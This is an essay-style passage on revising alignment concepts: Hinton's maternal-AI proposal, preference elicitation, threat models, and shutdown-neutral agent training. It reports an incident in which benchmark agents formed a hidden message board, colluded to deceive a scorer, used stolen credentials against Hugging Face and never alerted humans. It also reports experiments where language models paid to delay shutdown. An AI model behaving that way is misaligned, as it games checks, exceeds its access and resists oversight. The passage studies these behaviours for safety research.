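At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects any intelligent agent to try to stay alive and gain control, so he thinks attempts to dominate superintelligent machines will fail. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He added that most AIs with maternal instincts would not want to remove them, because they would not want people to die.

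Hinton has since repeated the idea. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), he wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so the proposal is a fallback for a world in which people can no longer dismiss their machines.

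The blog post *AI does not need “Mothers”. It needs maturity* (2025) objects to the gender in the metaphor. It accuses the field of having dismissed ethics as "soft" for decades and of now feminizing care instead of facing the political and economic causes of harm. Objections to machines as carers predate Hinton's proposal. *Helpless machines and true loving care givers* (2005) offered a feminist critique of robots that engineers present as friendly, understanding partners. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses Hinton's roles and recommends that humans bring up AI in a way that supports its autonomy. It predicts that AI raised this way would deceive less and cope better with unfamiliar situations. Developers could test both predictions.

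Feminist philosophers disagree about using mothering as a model. Held has used the relation between a child and a "mothering person", who may be a man, to criticize theories that reduce society to contracts. Tronto warns against taking mother and child as the standard case, because doing so romanticizes care and hides the many other people who provide it.

Hinton revises part of the inherited concept. His AI would care about people's welfare and look after them, not merely carry out their requests. But by calling this care an "instinct", he repeats the stereotype that mothers care automatically, when much of what they do is skilled, tiring work that they learn. He also leaves out how the people being cared for might respond. Babies can cry, but they can't discuss how their mothers treat them. They also grow up, while the people in Hinton's picture stay in the baby's position.

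Hinton's reasoning about coexistence still holds if we replace "maternal instincts" with "a stable aim of protecting people that outranks the system's other aims", but we lose the reassurance that such a relationship already exists. That reassurance was limited anyway, because evolution and human societies produced maternal care, and developers have neither to work with. Clients also direct, and can dismiss, lawyers who know far more than they do, although the gap in ability is much smaller. If developers specified care badly, a system that protects its own aims would protect that form of care too.

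Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to build a version of that proposal in a small simulated world. People become thirsty, and a "child" network can either bring them water or earn rewards from a separate task. The water is sometimes poisoned, and the network must then replace it before serving it. A "mother" network supervises the child only during training. After that, a veto blocks any action whose learned acceptability score is below one half, as long as at least one action reaches that score. In a related experiment on speech, the protected networks completed all 270 episodes without using a harmful word.

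Balogh also proves that a learner whose objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to the recipient will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harm. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own reward. In this world it comes from a list of harms that Balogh fixed in advance and that the thirsty people can't dispute. The experiment is about maintaining a standard that somebody has already chosen. The results would be the same if the mother network were called a supervisor.

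### Asking annotators for their reasons

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the information that a bare comparison leaves out. They asked 30 crowd workers to describe their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of two texts, an advertisement for a secretary and one for a beauty product. They highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and explained why. The researchers also interviewed five of the workers.

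The same person often drew on different parts of her identity for different texts. One Black woman tagged her gender when she criticized the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticized the skin product. Two women reacted in opposite ways to a line promising "flawless fairness". One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, and the other felt it implied she was ugly. Another worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilinguals.

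Some workers found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit privilege, and some gave very short or irrelevant answers. Arzberger and colleagues interpret these answers as deliberate withdrawal, though inattention would produce much the same answers. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. Workers spent much of that time on the introduction, so further texts would cost less.

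The study had no comparison group that rated the texts without the prompts, so it can't show how much the prompts changed anyone's judgement. The prompts also told workers to connect their views with their identity, so it isn't surprising that they did. Arzberger and colleagues say they wanted to understand individual judgements, not to produce data for optimization, and they didn't train a model on the results.

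The exercise is also incomplete from Harding's point of view, because the workers reflected on themselves but the researchers had chosen fairness as the value and defined it. A developer who wanted strong reflexivity would let workers question the definition too.

González Barman and colleagues recommend more varied groups of raters. They argue that no single rater has to be balanced, because people with definite and opposing views can produce a balanced result by interacting. Discussion could plausibly have this effect, but training a reward model on raters' judgments doesn't involve a discussion among them. Suppose a joke targets 10 of 100 raters. If 9 of those 10 call it harmful, but only 20% of the other 90 do, then 27 raters object and a majority vote passes the joke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to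 know more about it.

In a larger attempt, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and performed about as well on other tests. The participants had more influence than raters usually do, but the organizers still chose the country, the voting method and how to turn votes into rules.

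### Standards that people can contest

In the revised concept, a *value* is a standard for how a system should act in a particular role, which the people it affects can defend to one another and revise. Preferences are evidence about such standards. To use them as evidence, a developer has to record the conditions in which people expressed them:

q(A, B | g, o) = the share of group g that chooses A over B when the options o are open to them.

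In the garment town, q is 0.8 with one employer and 0.4 with several. If q stays on the same side of 0.5 for every relevant group and set of options, using a single score may do little harm. If q crosses 0.5, as it does here, the developer should ask people for their reasons before training on either figure. The developer should record replies from both the people the system helps and the people whose work it relies on, as Tronto's account of care suggests.

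Developers can test how much raters' choices depend on the options available to them. They could tell a random half of the raters about an existing free legal service and see whether the two halves choose differently. This would detect the effect of information. To detect whether preferences adapt to circumstances, developers would need to follow the same raters through a real change, such as a new labour law.

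None of this settles who should decide. In the example, the workers have a claim to set the standard for advice about overtime, but the factory's owner and customers are affected too. If everyone has an equal vote, the customers may outvote the others. If the workers' votes count for more, somebody has to justify the weighting and define who is a worker. A citizens' panel could make these decisions, but somebody has to choose its members and write its questions.

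Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask which norms people with different interests could agree on, and would allow different norms for different systems. That lowers the stakes of each decision, but people who benefit from the current arrangement can hold out longer in a negotiation than people who need a change. Political communities deal imperfectly with such problems through elections, courts and constitutions, and citizens can challenge the outcome. An AI company may have users in a hundred countries who share no such institution. For now, the company usually chooses the raters, options and weights itself, and the garment worker has no established way to object.

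## Recalculating threat models with the revised concepts

Alignment researchers who replace an inherited concept must reassess the dangers they used it to describe. A threat model may fail without the old concept, it may work just as well with the new one, or researchers may notice a danger they had overlooked. Three well-known threat models make good test cases because one relies on the utility-maximizing agent, another on intelligence as a single quantity, and the third on preferences as a substitute for values.

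### Takeover without a coherent utility function

In the classical version of this threat model, a machine maximizes one utility function, works out that power would help, and takes it. A system that pursues goals within limits considers only some of its options, so it will seek power only if it considers doing so and prefers that to the other options. The risk therefore depends heavily on how often such a system considers seeking power, and an incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about this.

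OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness, and no other, to retrieve a hidden string of text. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.

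Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One found a place in OpenAI's internal systems where it could leave messages for others, and about 1,200 agents came to use it as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to get the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they started joint projects to deceive it. Some hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and roughly 700 agents joined an attack on the company's systems. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records at all, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

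The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour of the attack. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An AI system classified the reasoning, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

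On one reading, the incident shows that the danger can arise without the classical agent. Many of the agents that joined had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They took on assignments from other agents, possibly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings. One decided for ethical reasons not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it went on using stolen credentials. Others ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done.

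The message board changed which options each agent considered. Suppose a single agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of thinking of some harmful option. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, but usually only one or two of them will have the idea. If they share a message board, once one of them has the idea, all of them will. Something like this happened on 11 July. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share soon passed 90%. Carlsmith's electricity planner was safe because it never considered taking power, but on that board another agent would have suggested it.

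Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as tasks grew longer. This inconsistency is also less reassuring when models pool their discoveries, because the group needs only one member to succeed.

On the other reading, the agents pursued goals in the classical way. They kept to the same aim for days and gathered resources for it, including internet access, credentials and administrator rights. Some explicitly weighed probabilities. One considered interfering with the scorer but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and carry perhaps a 20% risk of failing the task. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, after an outage, and the agents it launched from 7 July built new ones by the next day. Instrumental convergence predicts that different agents will repeatedly arrive at the same means.

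Even the sacrifices can fit a utility function. One agent with a large remaining budget gave up its run after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. It would lose 0.01 expected passes and the others would gain 0.3 in total. If it values another agent's pass at a twentieth of its own, the others' gain is worth 0.015 to it, which is more than the 0.01 it loses, so it should make the sacrifice.

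The trouble with this fit is that someone can choose the value of a twentieth after seeing what the agent did. The incident supports instrumental convergence much better than it supports the coherence argument. To reach a goal, the systems acquired resources they were not supposed to have. The incident doesn't show whether their preferences were complete, and an agent trained on human writing may use the word "utility" without having a utility function.

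The two readings also differ on how much power such agents would want. An agent that had organized much of the earlier work lost interest in the attack when its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and its task, which suggests it wanted access only as a means to complete that task. But two thirds of the agents in the sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure. Most of the runs ended abruptly on 12 July, probably because something outside the agents' control stopped them, so we don't know what they would have done if they had kept running.

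There are other reasons for caution. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that the investigators call "highly-persistent" and that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Hugging Face had locked out the remaining agents by 13 July. But people can't count on the agents to warn them. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

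### The intelligence explosion as automated research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The argument treats intelligence as a single quantity, so that a machine with more of it can always build one with even more. A capability profile instead lists separate skills, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing research problems. The argument then depends on whether AI systems with those skills speed up AI research enough to keep the improvements going.

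Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what "enough" means. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power. Automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve at finding them. Their condition is

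r × e × c > 1,

where the three factors describe the steps of a loop:

- *r* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
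- *c* is the number of points that come from a proportional increase in efficiency. It is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

The loop sustains itself if *e* is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. To estimate *e*, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that AI had made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

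In the formula's logarithmic units, 9% is 0.087, and 0.087 × 6.5 is about 0.56. An outside improvement that raises efficiency by 1% therefore leads, through better AI researchers, to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. The total is 1%/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. So a loop that doesn't sustain itself can still more than double the effect of an outside improvement. If the product were 0.9 instead of 0.56, the total effect would be ten times the original improvement.

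The margin between 9% and 15% isn't very secure. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. Averaging also hides recent changes. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added nearly 19%.

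But the fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and the economists think it is very likely too high. With a twofold gain, each point adds about 4%. A gain in engineers' output also overstates the gain in research, because experiments need computing power as well as people.

The companies' own evidence has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI also reports that its research organization uses 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Total effort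 would be 4.1 times what the people supply if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but only about 1.3 times if it were worth a tenth as much.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still choose the problems. OpenAI has announced an automated "research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest, because research has many bottlenecks. At Anthropic, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the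 problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, which it acknowledges makes the contest unfair, so the improvement between models is more informative than either score.

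A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development can look strong and still stall if AI's skills are uneven. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient still leaves the total slightly above 50, so overall efficiency can't double. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made the code that trains a small model run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Whether the model's speedup accelerates AI development as a whole depends on the resources the other steps need. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

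They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI could keep improving at optimizing code while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. Their calculation doesn't fully preserve this distinction, because it measures capability with a single index, and a model could score higher by improving at something unrelated to research. Using a single index brings back the old concept of general intelligence, which is another reason to treat the 15% as rough.

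On the available estimates, the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it is getting stronger. In METR (2026), a short note, two of the economists write that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The threat model survives, but its central event could be a company or government gaining a large lead in hacking and software within a year or two, rather than a machine surpassing people at everything. The leader's skills elsewhere might improve slowly, but everyone else would have less time to prepare.

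### When systems learn the right values and people still lose

In the usual version of the third threat model, developers train a system on imperfect records of what people want, so it learns the wrong utility function and pursues it. If values are instead standards that people work out together and can contest, people could lose the ability to uphold or change them even if a developer learns them correctly.

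Suppose the assistant in the garment town gives exactly the advice on overtime that the workers would defend, including how to complain. As long as the factory needs a thousand workers, the owner has to take their complaints seriously, because a strike would stop production. If machines take over 95% of the work, a strike by the remaining workers would reduce output by only about 5%. The assistant's advice would be as sound as before, but it would no longer help the workers much.

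Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. The effects can reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change laws that protect workers.

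Two related dangers are easy to confuse with this one.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Dependence on AI systems | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Influence over institutions that no longer need them | The skill to check AI systems or work without them | A say in decisions that a few people now make |
| Who gains control | Possibly nobody in particular | Possibly nobody, or the suppliers | A government, a company or a small group |
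| Does it need disobedient AI? | No | No | No, and obedient AI makes it easier |
| What would count against it | People keep control of institutions in which they do little of the work | People still catch errors and can do the work themselves | Courts, voters or rivals can still remove those in charge |

People who work with AI already depend on it to some extent. To study the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues had to analyze more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. The investigators fully disclosed that they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, but they also say they couldn't have done the work in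 the time they had without AI.

Dependence can also weaken the relationships in which people form and test their standards. One employee told Anthropic that work used to run on small favours between colleagues, and that each request now made to Claude is "a lost bid for human collaboration". According to Fortune, several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. A researcher probably loses nothing important by fixing a bug without a colleague, but colleagues who meet to fix bugs also discuss whether a project is a good idea, and they may not meet separately to do that. These are anecdotes from two unusual companies, and neither shows that anyone's values have changed.

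Power could become concentrated through a shorter chain of events. Anthropic thinks that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and that a government could use the same efficiency to watch its whole population. A government that needs thousands of officials and police officers for surveillance has to worry that some will refuse. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid progress might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions before the law adapted.

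The claim that people lose influence when institutions stop needing their work is disputable. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to upset them. Governments funded mainly by oil don't depend much on their citizens' taxes, and many are authoritarian, but Norway's is not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can keep serving people whose work they don't need if those people have already secured their rights. But Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its courts, army and ministries, and there is no close precedent for a state that could replace all of them.

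Gradual disempowerment is harder to estimate than the other threat models because people can lose influence over decades with no clear moment at which they lost it, whereas an agent either breaks into a company or doesn't. This makes gradual disempowerment easy to overlook, but also easy to claim whatever the evidence.

### An illustrative calculation

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The table's first column of figures contains his estimates. The second shows the result if someone lowers the fourth probability to 30% because they think real systems search for power less thoroughly than the classical agent. The figures in the second column are illustrative and aren't based on any measurement.

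| Premise | Carlsmith's original estimate | Illustrative revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Harmful power-seeking | 65% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 2.4% |

The revision cuts the risk by more than half. But Carlsmith's premises cover only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power against their designers' intentions. They leave out gradual disempowerment by obedient systems, which the revised concept of values brings into view. Suppose that this route has a 3% chance of leading to a catastrophe of the same size, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them does so is

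1 − (1 − 0.024) × (1 − 0.03) = 5.3%,

which is slightly more than the original figure. Any independent new route with a probability above about 2.8% would cancel the reduction.

Independence is also an assumption, and probably a wrong one, because both routes require advanced AI and competition among the companies that build it. If the two catastrophes could never happen together, the total would be 5.4%. If the power-seeking catastrophe happened only when the other did too, the total would be 3%, which is lower than Carlsmith's but higher than the 2.4% for power-seeking alone. Treating gradual disempowerment, dependence and concentrated power as three separate routes of 3% each would probably count some futures more than once.

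A reader who found the Hugging Face incident alarming might instead raise the probability of the fourth premise to 75%, which brings the product of all six to 5.9%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, a larger change than any made here. The exact results matter much less than how they arise. A critic can be right that an argument relies on a faulty concept, and right to lower the probability of the route that depends on it, but the total risk may stay the same because the better concept adds another route.

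But if the new route had a probability of 0.5%, the total would be 2.9%, and the revision would lower the estimated risk considerably. Determining which case applies requires a separate estimate for the new route, and there is little evidence to base one on.

### Whether the threat models survive any revision

Some defenders would say this was predictable, because the danger comes from what AI systems can do and not from the words researchers use. The agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not anybody calls them maximizers. If a critic removes one concept, researchers can describe the same danger with another, so the threat models, they would argue, should survive any conceptual revision.

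Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks the field has misunderstood general intelligence but still considers it dangerous. He defines it as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, as animals do. He argues that such an agent needs creativity, independence and lifelong learning to be useful, and that these would also enable it to deceive and disobey. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible, and that people should aim for agents whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone.

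Part of the danger remains in Minai's account because his definition of general intelligence includes it. He holds that any generally intelligent agent must have drives of its own, beginning with self-preservation. A system that carried out several days of research without such drives would not count as generally intelligent by his standard, but companies could still build it and use it widely. His argument gives no reason to expect that system to protect itself. That claim would need a separate argument, based on how the system was trained or on how survival would help it do its task.

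Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical version of the defence in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer's real aims are too complicated to write down, so an agent receives an approximation that scores only outcomes. They identify conditions under which almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Random behaviour is safe in their model, as when an untrained robot just falls over. They also imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on safety tests. A clumsy agent would cause small problems at worst, but an extremely competent one might find a way to score well that ruins the grid.

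The proof requires an agent that knows its environment and picks the best of all available policies, which is the classical maximizer. The conclusion no longer follows automatically for a system that considers a limited number of options. If one plan in a million scores better than every ordinary plan but wrecks the grid, a system that looks at a thousand random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while a system that looks at ten million is almost certain to find one. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and even produces valuable results, so their conclusion depends on the agent's capability, which the revised concept limits.

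A defender can answer that limits on search don't last. Developers want more capable agents, and agents that share their discoveries search more widely as a group than any one could alone. This is a good answer, and the Hugging Face incident supports it. But it is a claim about how AI systems develop and communicate, so evidence could refute it. If developers kept agents from communicating, or trained them to stop when a task was impossible, the probability of takeover by this route should fall.

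The prediction of an intelligence explosion also depends on the concepts used. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would unquestionably lead to one. If we replace the idea of a quantity of intelligence with automated research, an explosion follows only if the product of three measurable factors stays above 1, and a better estimate of any one of them could rule it out for now.

The defence is strongest against critics who think a flawed definition means there is no danger. It does not hold for every revision, because a threat model describes the steps and conditions that would lead to a harm, and some revisions remove a step. A defender whose estimate stays the same after a step is removed should be able to say which other step or route makes up the difference.

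## Choosing research priorities after the revision

Revising a concept can leave the total risk unchanged and still change which research would reduce it. If a laboratory expected trouble only from a single powerful maximizer, for instance, it may have nobody studying how agents influence one another. A research director can look for such mismatches by sorting the laboratory's projects:

1. List the projects and the result each one should produce.
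2. Mark the concept each result depends on. To find it, replace the concept with its revised version and check whether the result would still be useful.
3. Divide the projects into those worth doing under any version of the concept, those that lose value under the revised version, and those that gain value.
4. For each project that loses value, check whether a small change in its design would restore it.

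The table applies this to eight kinds of project.

| Project | Concept it depends on | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating incidents | None of the three | Worth doing either way |
| Interpretability | Usually none of the three | Worth doing either way |
| Proving theorems about power-seeking | The utility-maximizing agent | Loses value |
| Forecasting when AGI will arrive | Intelligence as a single level | Loses value |
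| Learning reward functions from behaviour | Preferences as a substitute for values | Loses value |
| Testing capabilities by domain | A capability profile | Gains value |
| Multi-agent safety | Agents that consider only some of their options | Gains value |
| Public participation in setting model behaviour | Values as standards people can contest | Gains value |

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face worked from records of what the agents did, so most of their findings hold whether or not the agents were maximizers. The same is usually true of findings from interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model. Being able to tell when a model is concealing something is useful whatever its preferences are like. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) suggests using interpretability techniques for the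 audits that AI ethicists ask for. But a project that searched a network for its one utility function would become less valuable, because there may be no such function.

Theorems about power-seeking usually describe ideal maximizers, and some also make strong assumptions about training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that, under this assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at best an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone, because it had never seen one. Current models generalize much better than that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier results by Alexander Turner and colleagues: we can't infer much about how an agent will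 behave from how it would behave under most rearrangements of its values. Theorists could restore some of these theorems' value by using measurements of what models learn in training.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, given some assumptions about what counts as a goal, reward functions can represent an agent's goals if and only if its preferences satisfy five axioms, one of which is completeness. If a woman has no preference between two careers, a program that infers her reward function from her behaviour will have to assign her one she doesn't have. Inferring reward functions is still useful for tasks such as grocery shopping, and the program could infer more about people's preferences if it also recorded which options they had.

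Forecasts of AGI become less valuable because a system might match people at hacking years before it matches them at management. Forecasts of particular abilities avoid this problem, and tests by domain provide data for them. Multi-agent safety research becomes more valuable because agents that consider only some options can get harmful ideas from one another, as they did on the message board. Public participation also becomes more valuable if participants can give reasons and challenge the questions, but a project that only counts votes would gain little.

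### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Giving up part of a concept can also lead to new technical work. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that lets people switch it off. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have a reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that all of them assume complete preferences. An agent with no preferential gap between a short run and a long one will either prefer one of them or choose whichever brings a small extra benefit.

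In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) deliberately drops completeness and proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything an agent does until it shuts down. Such an agent would prefer a good report to a bad one if both took an hour, but it would have no preference between a one-hour report and a two-hour report, however good either was. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will also be *neutral*, meaning roughly that it never gives anything up to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

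Cullen and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. In their simplest experiments, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins until it shuts down, and it can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. It plays the same grid 32 times. On run *i* its reward is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where *a* is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is the value of the coins it collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1.

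Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. If it chooses the long one again and collects as many coins as it can, its reward is 0.9^(4 − 2) = 0.81. If it switches to the short one and again collects as many as it can, its reward is 0.9^(0 − 2) = 1.23. The agent therefore does best by varying its choice, but it can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices. The best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available.

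The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. On grids not used in training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and those with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. (An agent that chose one length 80% of the time would score 0.72.) The agents with the new reward also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they had chosen, by 11% and 17%. The researchers hadn't expected this and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

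They then trained four language models on 2,048 written tasks in which a model chose when to be shut down and how well to work. Afterwards they tested whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown, which the training had not covered. In one test, a model summarizing a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a summary worth 3 points, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would leave a summary worth 9. It can write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the time this takes lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5, so an agent maximizing expected score would write it. A neutral agent would not, because the summary would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

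The table gives the share of answers in which each model paid to delay shutdown. The figures come from the version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* corrected on 7 October 2026. In the low-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
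| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A neutral model would never pay, so the training moved the models in the right direction, but not very far. Randomness alone could explain a drop from 87% toward 50%, but not the rates below 50% that two of the models reached on the low-gain test. The models also still changed the time of shutdown in at least 95% of cases when doing so improved their work. However, they were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and the team has not yet tested the method on agents doing realistic work.

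The results looked much better in an earlier version, which reported that training had cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. The team then discovered that the order of the options had partly caused some of the results, and repeated the experiments with larger models and the options in random order.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers a hundred, an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets a hundred, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages about 50. The neutral agent would still get full marks for usefulness on the team's measure, which compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by useful. In the legal example, neutrality loses 0.4 points out of 5.5, or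 about 7%. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this.

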